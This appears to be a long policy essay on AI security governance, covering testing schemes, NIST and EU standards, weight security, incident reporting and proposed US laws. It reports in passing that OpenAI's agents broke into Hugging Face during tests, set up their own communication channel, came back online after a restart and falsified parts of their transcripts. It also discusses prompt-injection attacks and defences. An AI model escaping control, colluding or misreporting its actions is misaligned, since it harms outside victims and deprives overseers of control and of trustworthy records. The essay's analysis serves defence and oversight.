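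Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of any chatbot capable of influencing opinion, and to register it with the Cyberspace Administration, before offering it to the public. Under official guidance from 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and answer nearly all the harmless ones. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025, so prior approval evidently doesn't stop companies from releasing products. However, much of the forbidden material is political, and a model could pass by refusing to discuss the Communist Party while remaining vulnerable to prompt injection.

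South Korea separates AI testing from enforcement. A law in force since January 2026 gives its testing institute a legal basis, but the science ministry enforces the rules. A developer can therefore show the institute a problem without directly reporting it to the ministry that issues fines. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so there has been little chance to see how well the system works.

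### Executive Order 14409

The United States gave the central role to an intelligence agency. The text of the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a testing scheme within 60 days. (The order's separate clearinghouse for software flaws is a form of support for defenders, not part of this scheme.)

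A developer that is about to finish a new model may ask the government whether the model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Officials run classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director compares the result with a threshold and decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director and others. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that a bank or a power company, for example, can fix its systems before attackers get the same tool.

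The developer may decline at any stage. The order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Trump had refused to sign a nearly identical draft less than two weeks earlier. The only substantive difference was that the draft allowed 90 days of access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

This design has two large gaps. The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The access period also comes just before release, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The scheme would probably not have prevented that breach if it had been running in July.

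It is also doubtful how voluntary the scheme is. Less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The shutdown lasted nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. The export order rested on a different power, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would surely remember it.

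An official confirmed on 3 August that the Trump administration had finished its AI framework and would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

OpenAI is the only developer known to have used the review process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other developers may also have taken part, but neither they nor the government have to disclose it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed Astra.

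The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had seen a preview, but open-source developers were mostly left to guess what it contained. This makes it hard for small developers to prepare for the test.

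The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a nonprofit that De Mooy advises, proposed judging the scheme by five questions, and the text of the order answers them rather badly:

- What makes a model covered? The threshold is classified.
- How long can a review last? Access lasts up to 30 days, but the order doesn't say what happens if the testers haven't finished.
- Who gets early access, and by what criteria? The government and the developer choose, and the order contains no criteria.
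- What can a developer do about a wrong decision? The order provides no appeal and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.
- What will the public learn? The order doesn't require the government to publish anything.

The confidential framework may contain better answers. An appeal process is also less necessary in a voluntary scheme than in a licensing scheme, because a developer that disagrees can, at least in theory, release its model anyway.

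### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

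The White House has released few details, so most of what is known comes from press accounts of the group's charter. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. The group will study risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. It is also supposed to consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report must cover both the risks of AI and the harm that excessive regulation might do. The report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

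Two House Democrats doubted that the Force would achieve much. Lori Trahan said that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just publicity. Their doubts are reasonable, since a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he creates one. But several of the Force's members can act under existing law. The FTC, for instance, can sue a company that deceives consumers about its security.

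Clayton has talked like a regulator. On 17 October he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected, according to MeriTalk. He was also considering mandatory incident reports. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force on AI crime and lawsuits, which will be the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

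Most recently, on 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether the companies met these deadlines if somebody publishes the results.

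### Who should do the testing?

The best argument for having an intelligence agency test AI models is that it knows what capable attackers do. The NSA can compare a model's hacking with methods that foreign states use and no civilian tester has seen. It also has experience guarding secrets, which matters if a test requires a copy of a dangerous model.

But the NSA attacks computers as well as defending them. It kept secret the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited, and 30 days of exclusive access to the world's best hacking model would strongly tempt it to find flaws for its own use. The June order calls for restrictions on how the government uses the models, but outsiders can't check whether they are followed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet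 it. It proposes involving federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers. But the Defense Department funds these centres, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

A civilian agency can speak more freely, but CAISI's experience suggests that it needs protection to do so. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The framework was ready by August, but in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence.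 They may be right, and CAISI certainly needs the money, but it would also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress.

There is a good case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a network would help the next attacker, and once test questions are public, developers can train their models to pass. These are reasons to hide methods, but not every conclusion. De Mooy points out that the American government has long published the encryption strength or hardware speed that triggers an export control, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to express as a single number, but the NSA could still publish a plain description of the abilities that trigger a review. A hospital choosing an AI agent could use a statement of whether the underlying model passed or failed.

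Concentrating the work in one body makes sense because skilled testers are scarce and developers don't want to repeat the same exercise for five departments. The American arrangement, with the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, CAISI and two task forces, looks wasteful by that standard. But duplication has an advantage, because AISI in London could still publish findings about American models after CAISI went quiet. Sector regulators also know things that a central laboratory doesn't, such as which cancelled hospital appointments are dangerous.

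The hardest choice is whether to give the testers legal power over the companies. Developers share more with advisers who help them, which is how AISI got access to unreleased safeguards. A company that expects a fine for every flaw may involve its lawyers in the testing or avoid looking for flaws. OpenAI's support for a stronger CAISI is consistent with this, though OpenAI may also have preferred CAISI to security officials who could slow its releases.

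A developer can end its relationship with a government tester that has no legal powers, and the developers most in need of testing are also the most likely to refuse it. In April 2024, months after leading companies had agreed at a British summit to let governments test their models, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the UK institute access before release. Access has improved since then, but for the companies' own reasons. Like METR, such a government tester depends on the developer to invite it back, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the developer.

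A right of access would solve that problem without requiring the testers to enforce it. They could keep working by agreement most of the time, while a separate regulator could compel a developer that refused. American aviation has used a similar division since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. The EU AI Office both tests and enforces, and it has had its full powers only since August. It is too early to know whether a developer that hands over a model under threat of a fine will also explain where to look for its weaknesses.

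## What do security standards for AI require?

Testers can pass or fail an AI system only against a statement of what it should do. A technical standard provides that statement by setting out what a product or organisation must do, in terms that someone else can check. For example, an inspector can check whether a booking system meets the requirement that "the agent may open only the record of the patient whose email it is answering, and must log each record it opens", whereas "the booking agent must be secure" is too vague to check.

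In the United States, staff at NIST, a government agency, draft standards and invite the public to comment. In Europe, private bodies such as CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do most of the work, and their committees draw heavily on company experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. These members know how the products work but have a reason to require only what their employers already do.

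### How a voluntary text becomes an obligation

Most AI security standards are voluntary, but governments can make them hard for companies to refuse, most simply through purchasing rules. Since 2006, US federal agencies have had to apply SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, to their own systems, and they pass many of its requirements on to suppliers. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposes using purchasing rules for AI too. Agencies would buy only agents with the minimum autonomy their task requires, and vendors would have to list the data, models and outside components in each product.

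Private contracts can also require security measures. Shops that take payment cards agree to follow the card industry's security standard, whether or not a law requires it. Insurers ask about particular security controls before they sell a policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

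A court can also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but an American appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. A company that sold a leaky booking agent could not excuse itself by pointing to equally careless rivals. A published standard would help the patients show that the missing precaution was feasible. Following a standard can also protect a company. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

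The European Union's AI Act gives standards more force than any of these. If the European Commission requests a standard and then cites it in the Union's Official Journal, the law presumes that a high-risk AI system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that its system meets those requirements.

### NIST's unfinished drafts

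NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes plans for a set of overlays, each a selection of controls from SP 800-53 adapted to one kind of system. The overlays would cover language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST does not require anyone to use them.

In January 2026, NIST published an outline for predictive models, such as one that ranks job applicants (NIST, 2026). Under it, organisations would give each user, service and model only the access rights it needs, test changes in a separate environment, stop data from leaving the network, and accept input only from trusted sources in approved formats. A booking agent could not follow the trusted-sources rule, because it has to read email from anyone who might be a patient. Agents need their own overlay, which comes last in NIST's plan.

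NIST meant to publish its first full draft by mid-2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026 the project's page still listed no full draft. FDD had asked in March for temporary guidance because federal agencies were already using AI agents.

The Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, is also a draft. NIST (2025) divided it into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Much of it therefore concerns ordinary cybersecurity. NIST was still reviewing comments in November 2026, more than nine months after the comment deadline, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, the renamed project's page.

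NIST's work on agents has moved faster. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary and revocable access, and its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles.

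The most concrete American text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 for developers that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices* advises developers to restrict agents to a list of approved network connections, discard each computer after one test, build a quick way to stop an agent, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

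Some of these practices might have shortened the Hugging Face incident. The agencies want developers to confine communication between agents to intended channels, but OpenAI's agents improvised their own message board. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should also check their monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents. Such checks might have helped OpenAI, whose agents got back online a day after the company restarted its evaluations. A list of approved connections would have helped less, because the agents first got out through software that OpenAI had given them.

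Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the practices neglect outsiders harmed by an agent. He is an executive at a security company, and the practices do include coordinating with affected parties, but his complaint is partly justified. The practices offer a company like Hugging Face little help in recognising or stopping somebody else's agent. They also exclude prompt injection from their definition of a "control incident", on the grounds that an agent obeying an attacker is following an instruction. A hospital whose agent forwards patient records because of a hidden instruction would therefore need other guidance. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to counter them, with comments open until 18 December.

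### British, European and Five Eyes texts

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. In January 2026, ETSI announced a European standard based on it, EN 304 223. Both have 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. An organisation must keep an inventory of its AI assets and their connections, limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, and log what the system and its users do. Models need security testing before release, and developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

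Developers should also publish a cryptographic hash of each model component they supply, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The booking agent's vendor can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the published one, which would reveal tampering between the developer and the vendor. It would not reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, because the backdoor would already have been in the file when the developer computed the hash.

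A developer that follows EN 304 223 is not presumed to comply with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards for the Act. Their draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is meant to detail the Act's requirement that high-risk systems resist data poisoning, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidential information. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and later aimed for the end of 2026. Until the Commission cites a finished standard, developers must work out for themselves what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. An agent that only books appointments probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so prEN 18282, which would have the most legal force, may not apply to it.

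Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 for organisations that run models others developed. The agencies advise keeping the weights in a protected store apart from the rest of the network, checking a model's digital signature or checksum before using it, and requiring administrators to use a phishing-resistant login. A hospital that reaches its model through a vendor's website never holds the weights, so it can use only part of this advice. In May 2025 the American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies added guidance on data, including signing each trusted revision of a dataset so that later tampering can be detected.

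### RAND's five levels

Model weights need separate treatment because a thief who copies them once can keep them forever. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What such an attacker might spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
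| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

A company can meet the lower levels with ordinary good practice, such as patching software promptly and using strong log-ins. To stop gangs and insiders, it also has to keep the model's weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people who can reach them. Stopping the best state hackers would require isolated networks and special hardware that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them.

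Among other measures, RAND suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, and copying it at ten kilobytes a second would take more than three years. A laboratory could impose such a limit on an isolated research computer, but a service that answers millions of customers has to send out data much faster, and a thief could hide the stolen data in that traffic.

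Most public information about the security levels laboratories have reached comes from the laboratories themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put in place more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data, to protect its weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. The controls were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim fell somewhat short of SL3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations apply when a model reaches those abilities, so they don't show what security the company already had in place.

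SL5 is further off. IFP's essay, whose authors also worked on the RAND report, puts it "years away" even if national security depended on it, and says no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from the most capable states. The essay calls for the American government to spend two to three years coordinating the work and to help pay for it, with tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres alone. The two to three years are not an estimate of when SL5 will be reached, and some of the parts were still research projects in 2026, when the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked secure hardware for processing weights fourth among the field's top priorities.

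A laboratory's security level can also fall while its defences stay the same. If AI lets one person with $10,000 do what used to take a gang with $1 million, defences that were good enough for SL2 no longer are.

### Seven controls for the booking agent

RAND's security levels would do little to protect the hospital, whose main problem is an agent that reads email from strangers and can open patient records. The table shows how the controls that recur in the other standards would apply to the hospital.

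| Control | At the hospital | What it would stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of each agent's model, supplier, add-ons and tokens | Old agents running on after everyone has forgotten them | An attack on an agent on the list |
| Least privilege | The agent can open only the sender's record | Theft of every patient's record | Misuse of the access it still has |
| Separation of untrusted input | A model without tools reads the email and passes on only a name, a date and a type of request | A hidden order to forward other patients' emails | A false request in the correct form |
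| Logging | A record of each action, outside the agent's reach | Damage going unnoticed for months | The first loss |
| Human approval | A clerk confirms each cancellation | An agent emptying the waiting list | A mistake that the clerk doesn't spot |
| Updates | The supplier repairs flaws and tests again | Attacks through known flaws | New flaws, including any in the update |
| Shutdown | Staff can revoke the agent's tokens at once | Further damage | Damage already done |

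The hospital can't keep the inventory complete by hand if staff can install agents themselves. A Gartner analyst cited in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* recommends tools that find every agent running at a given moment. Add-ons can also be a security risk. According to FDD, a security firm found 824 malicious or unauthorised add-ons among roughly 10,700 on one marketplace for agents.

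Ordinary software has to enforce least privilege, because an instruction such as "open only the sender's record" is text that the model can misread. Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet Federal said in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, "You can't expect the model to protect itself." The software also needs a reliable way to identify the sender, because anyone can forge the address on an email. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission systems for agents third in importance.

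A log helps only if it correctly identifies who or what acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent works through an employee's account, the records don't show which of them acted. If the booking agent uses a clerk's password, investigators may start by questioning the clerk about the agent's actions. The log should also be stored where the agent can't access it, as Parnes recommends, since METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

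American officials disagree about human approval. MeriTalk quotes a border agency adviser who wants a person always involved and an agriculture department official who doubts that his department has the staff. Whether approval is practical depends on which actions need it. If the hospital's agent handles 1,000 emails a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking everything would take more than eight hours. The hospital would need a clerk for that job alone, and the clerk might get bored and approve anything. If 50 of the emails lead to cancellations, checking only those takes 25 minutes. Routine bookings can go unchecked because a wrong one is fairly easy to reverse.

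Operators also need a plan for working without an AI system after they shut it down. A hospital that has dismissed its booking staff can't shut down its AI booking system without disrupting appointments.

### Limiting the damage when there is no fix

None of these controls makes the model itself immune to prompt injection, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that there may never be a complete cure, according to FDD. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

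That result is a serious problem for any standard that relies on testing. Hundreds of random test emails may all fail to fool the agent, but an attacker will look for one unlike them. Even if a filter has a 99 percent chance of catching each hidden instruction, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 200 different ones has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through.

Standards can still limit what the attacker gains. If the agent can open 50,000 records, one successful email may expose them all, but with least privilege it exposes only one. FDD recommends identifying outcomes that must never happen and designing agents without the power to cause them. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned that an agent can leak private data if it can read that data, read material from strangers, and send information out. The booking agent does all three. If separate software lets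 it send only fixed confirmations to the address in the patient's file, a hidden instruction can no longer make it email records to an outsider. The instruction could still make it cancel an appointment.

More ambitious designs separate trusted instructions from untrusted text throughout the system. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. The system completed 77 percent of test tasks with a formal guarantee of security, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. The guarantee covers only the rules people have written, and it does not ensure that outside material, such as an email, is accurate.

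A hospital could probably accept that loss for an agent that only books appointments. The loss would be harder to accept for a general office assistant, which is useful largely because it can read anything and write to anyone. A standard for that kind of agent might have to forbid some combinations of access outright. The people writing it would have to make that decision while the designs are still changing, which is one reason people object to writing standards early.

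## What can the law require of AI developers?

No US federal law yet requires AI developers in particular to protect their models, report an escape or hire an auditor. The European Union, China and a few American states have binding rules, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Many of these existing and proposed rules would not have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, because the model involved was still being tested and had not been released.

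Most laws on frontier models apply only to developers who use a great deal of computing power. The laws measure this by the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model, which a developer can count before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. The count is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. The broadest federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. A model that could hack as well as those covered, but was trained with fewer operations, could therefore fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

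| Law | In force | Who it covers | First incident report due | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026; the rest from December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | 24 hours | 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
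| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's rules on generative AI and network incidents | Since August 2023 and November 2025 | Public AI services; for incidents, all network operators | 4 hours for serious incidents, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |

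A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million under the EU's AI Act, but only $1 million for a violation in California. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day would take at least 600 days to reach the European maximum.

### Security measures

The AI Act has separate security rules for uses of AI and for AI models. Article 15 sets the cybersecurity requirement for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. CEN and CENELEC have not finished the standard that is meant to detail this requirement. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 in most cases, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

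Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must test these models against attack and give "adequate" protection to the models and the computers that hold them. Developers who sign a more specific code of practice from 2025 agree to defend unreleased weights against insiders and outside hackers who don't work for a state. A developer may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must show the EU AI Office that it complies with the Act in some other way.

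California's SB 53 leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish its own safety plan, including how it protects unreleased weights, and the state can fine it for breaking the plan. This suits a technology that changes faster than legislation, but a company can comply by promising little. The FRONTIER Act would keep California's design but add minimum requirements for the plans, set by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

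A different law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, will cover the firm that sells the hospital its booking agent if the hospital installs the program, but generally not if the hospital only reaches it through a website. From December 2027, the Act will forbid companies to sell software in the EU with known exploitable flaws and will normally require security updates for at least five years. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that British ministers introduced in November 2025 dealt with essential services, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers, with fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of turnover. It wasn't aimed at AI developers, though it could affect the data centres that hold their models.

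### Incident reports

Reporting duties exist largely because a weakness at one company is often present at others, as Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure. How much is reported depends on how the law defines an incident. California counts the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act copies California's list but drops that condition. It would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.

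Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that OpenAI's breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill would keep incident reports confidential. They would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who ask for them, and Congress and the president would get anonymised totals once a year from 2028. The reporting rules don't require the developer to warn the victim. An earlier draft protected employees who report dangers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no such protection.

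The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would also cover near misses, where only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm.

It is hard to define "incident" in a way that includes near misses without including everything. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers do most of this work in advance. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. For example, the developer might claim that the system can't help someone with no security training attack the power grid, and cite an experiment in which novices did no better with the system than without it.

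An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer finds that its system is helping someone attack a substation, it must tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model and documents, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

Ortega takes the idea from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. American nuclear plants must report some faults in safety equipment even if nothing has leaked. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The analogy is imperfect because a reactor has a known set of pumps and valves, while nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do.

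The scheme's main advantage is speed. The OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead" to harm. A night shift without a water engineer may be unable to judge that for an attack on a water plant. Under Ortega's scheme, the staff would instead compare the event with claims the company has already written down. But a developer could report less by claiming less, so Ortega suggests that the government check the cases before release. He does not specify how much an event must weaken a claim before it counts.

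According to ExecutiveGov, the ROOT CAUSE Act, a Republican bill with a Democratic co-sponsor, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. A majority of the board would have to vote to open an investigation. The board could recommend changes but not order them, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, which should make witnesses more candid. A board created by statute would also be harder to abolish than the similar board for cyber incidents that the government had from 2022 until the administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

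### Outside audits

The law can require checks on whether a developer keeps its promises and on whether those promises are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require an auditor to make the first check every year at developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. Those that had spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures were adequate. If a developer's plan says that it inspects its test network once a month, the auditor can confirm that it did, but only the verifier would judge whether monthly inspections are enough.

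Developers would pay both the auditor and the verifier, much as vendors paid the lenient product testers that Anderson described. The bill contains safeguards. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But probably only a handful of developers are big enough to need a verifier, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income.

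The verifier's standard is also questionable. The bill calls mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits but has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially those who would get none of the benefits.

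Illinois now requires audits too, under its frontier safety law, SB 315, and California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Testing before release

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a review similar to the voluntary one in the June order. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model has serious hacking abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

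If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead anyway. This keeps a slow office from blocking products indefinitely, but an understaffed office would approve models by default. Reviews could cause long delays even if everyone meets their deadlines. A developer that substantially modified its model every 90 days might have each version under review for 60 of them. Reviews would also delay security fixes if those counted as substantial modifications.

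### The power to stop a system

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a cyberattack or a model evading control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that disobeyed an order could face penalties of $10 million a day.

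Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill with a similar threshold but a slower procedure. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has its own interest in requiring a judge, since two of its models were subject to an export order in June. A judge can protect a company from a mistaken or vindictive official, but an AI agent can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare the case. An order that took effect at once and lapsed unless a court confirmed it would give much of the same protection with less delay.

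The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems, cut off users, reduce computing power and disable particular abilities. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, companies would operate these controls themselves, but the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use whichever was proportionate to the danger. The department could act after unintended behaviour had caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or before any harm if the system sabotaged a shutdown command or hid its actions from monitors.

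The bill also lists moving users to a backup or an earlier version, which would matter to a hospital that no longer has booking clerks. Such a switch works only on computers that the company controls, so it would not stop a stolen copy or a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Liability

Liability can make developers careful without officials choosing the precautions, as it made American banks careful about cash-machine fraud. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues that America needs no new liability laws for AI because the common law, which judges develop case by case, already applies.

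That may be true for a patient injured by an AI system, but it is less reassuring for a victim like Hugging Face. American courts often refuse damages when carelessness causes financial loss but no injury or property damage. The main federal law against hacking requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break in. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that address this gap, Trahan's CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Both would create grounds for holding the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

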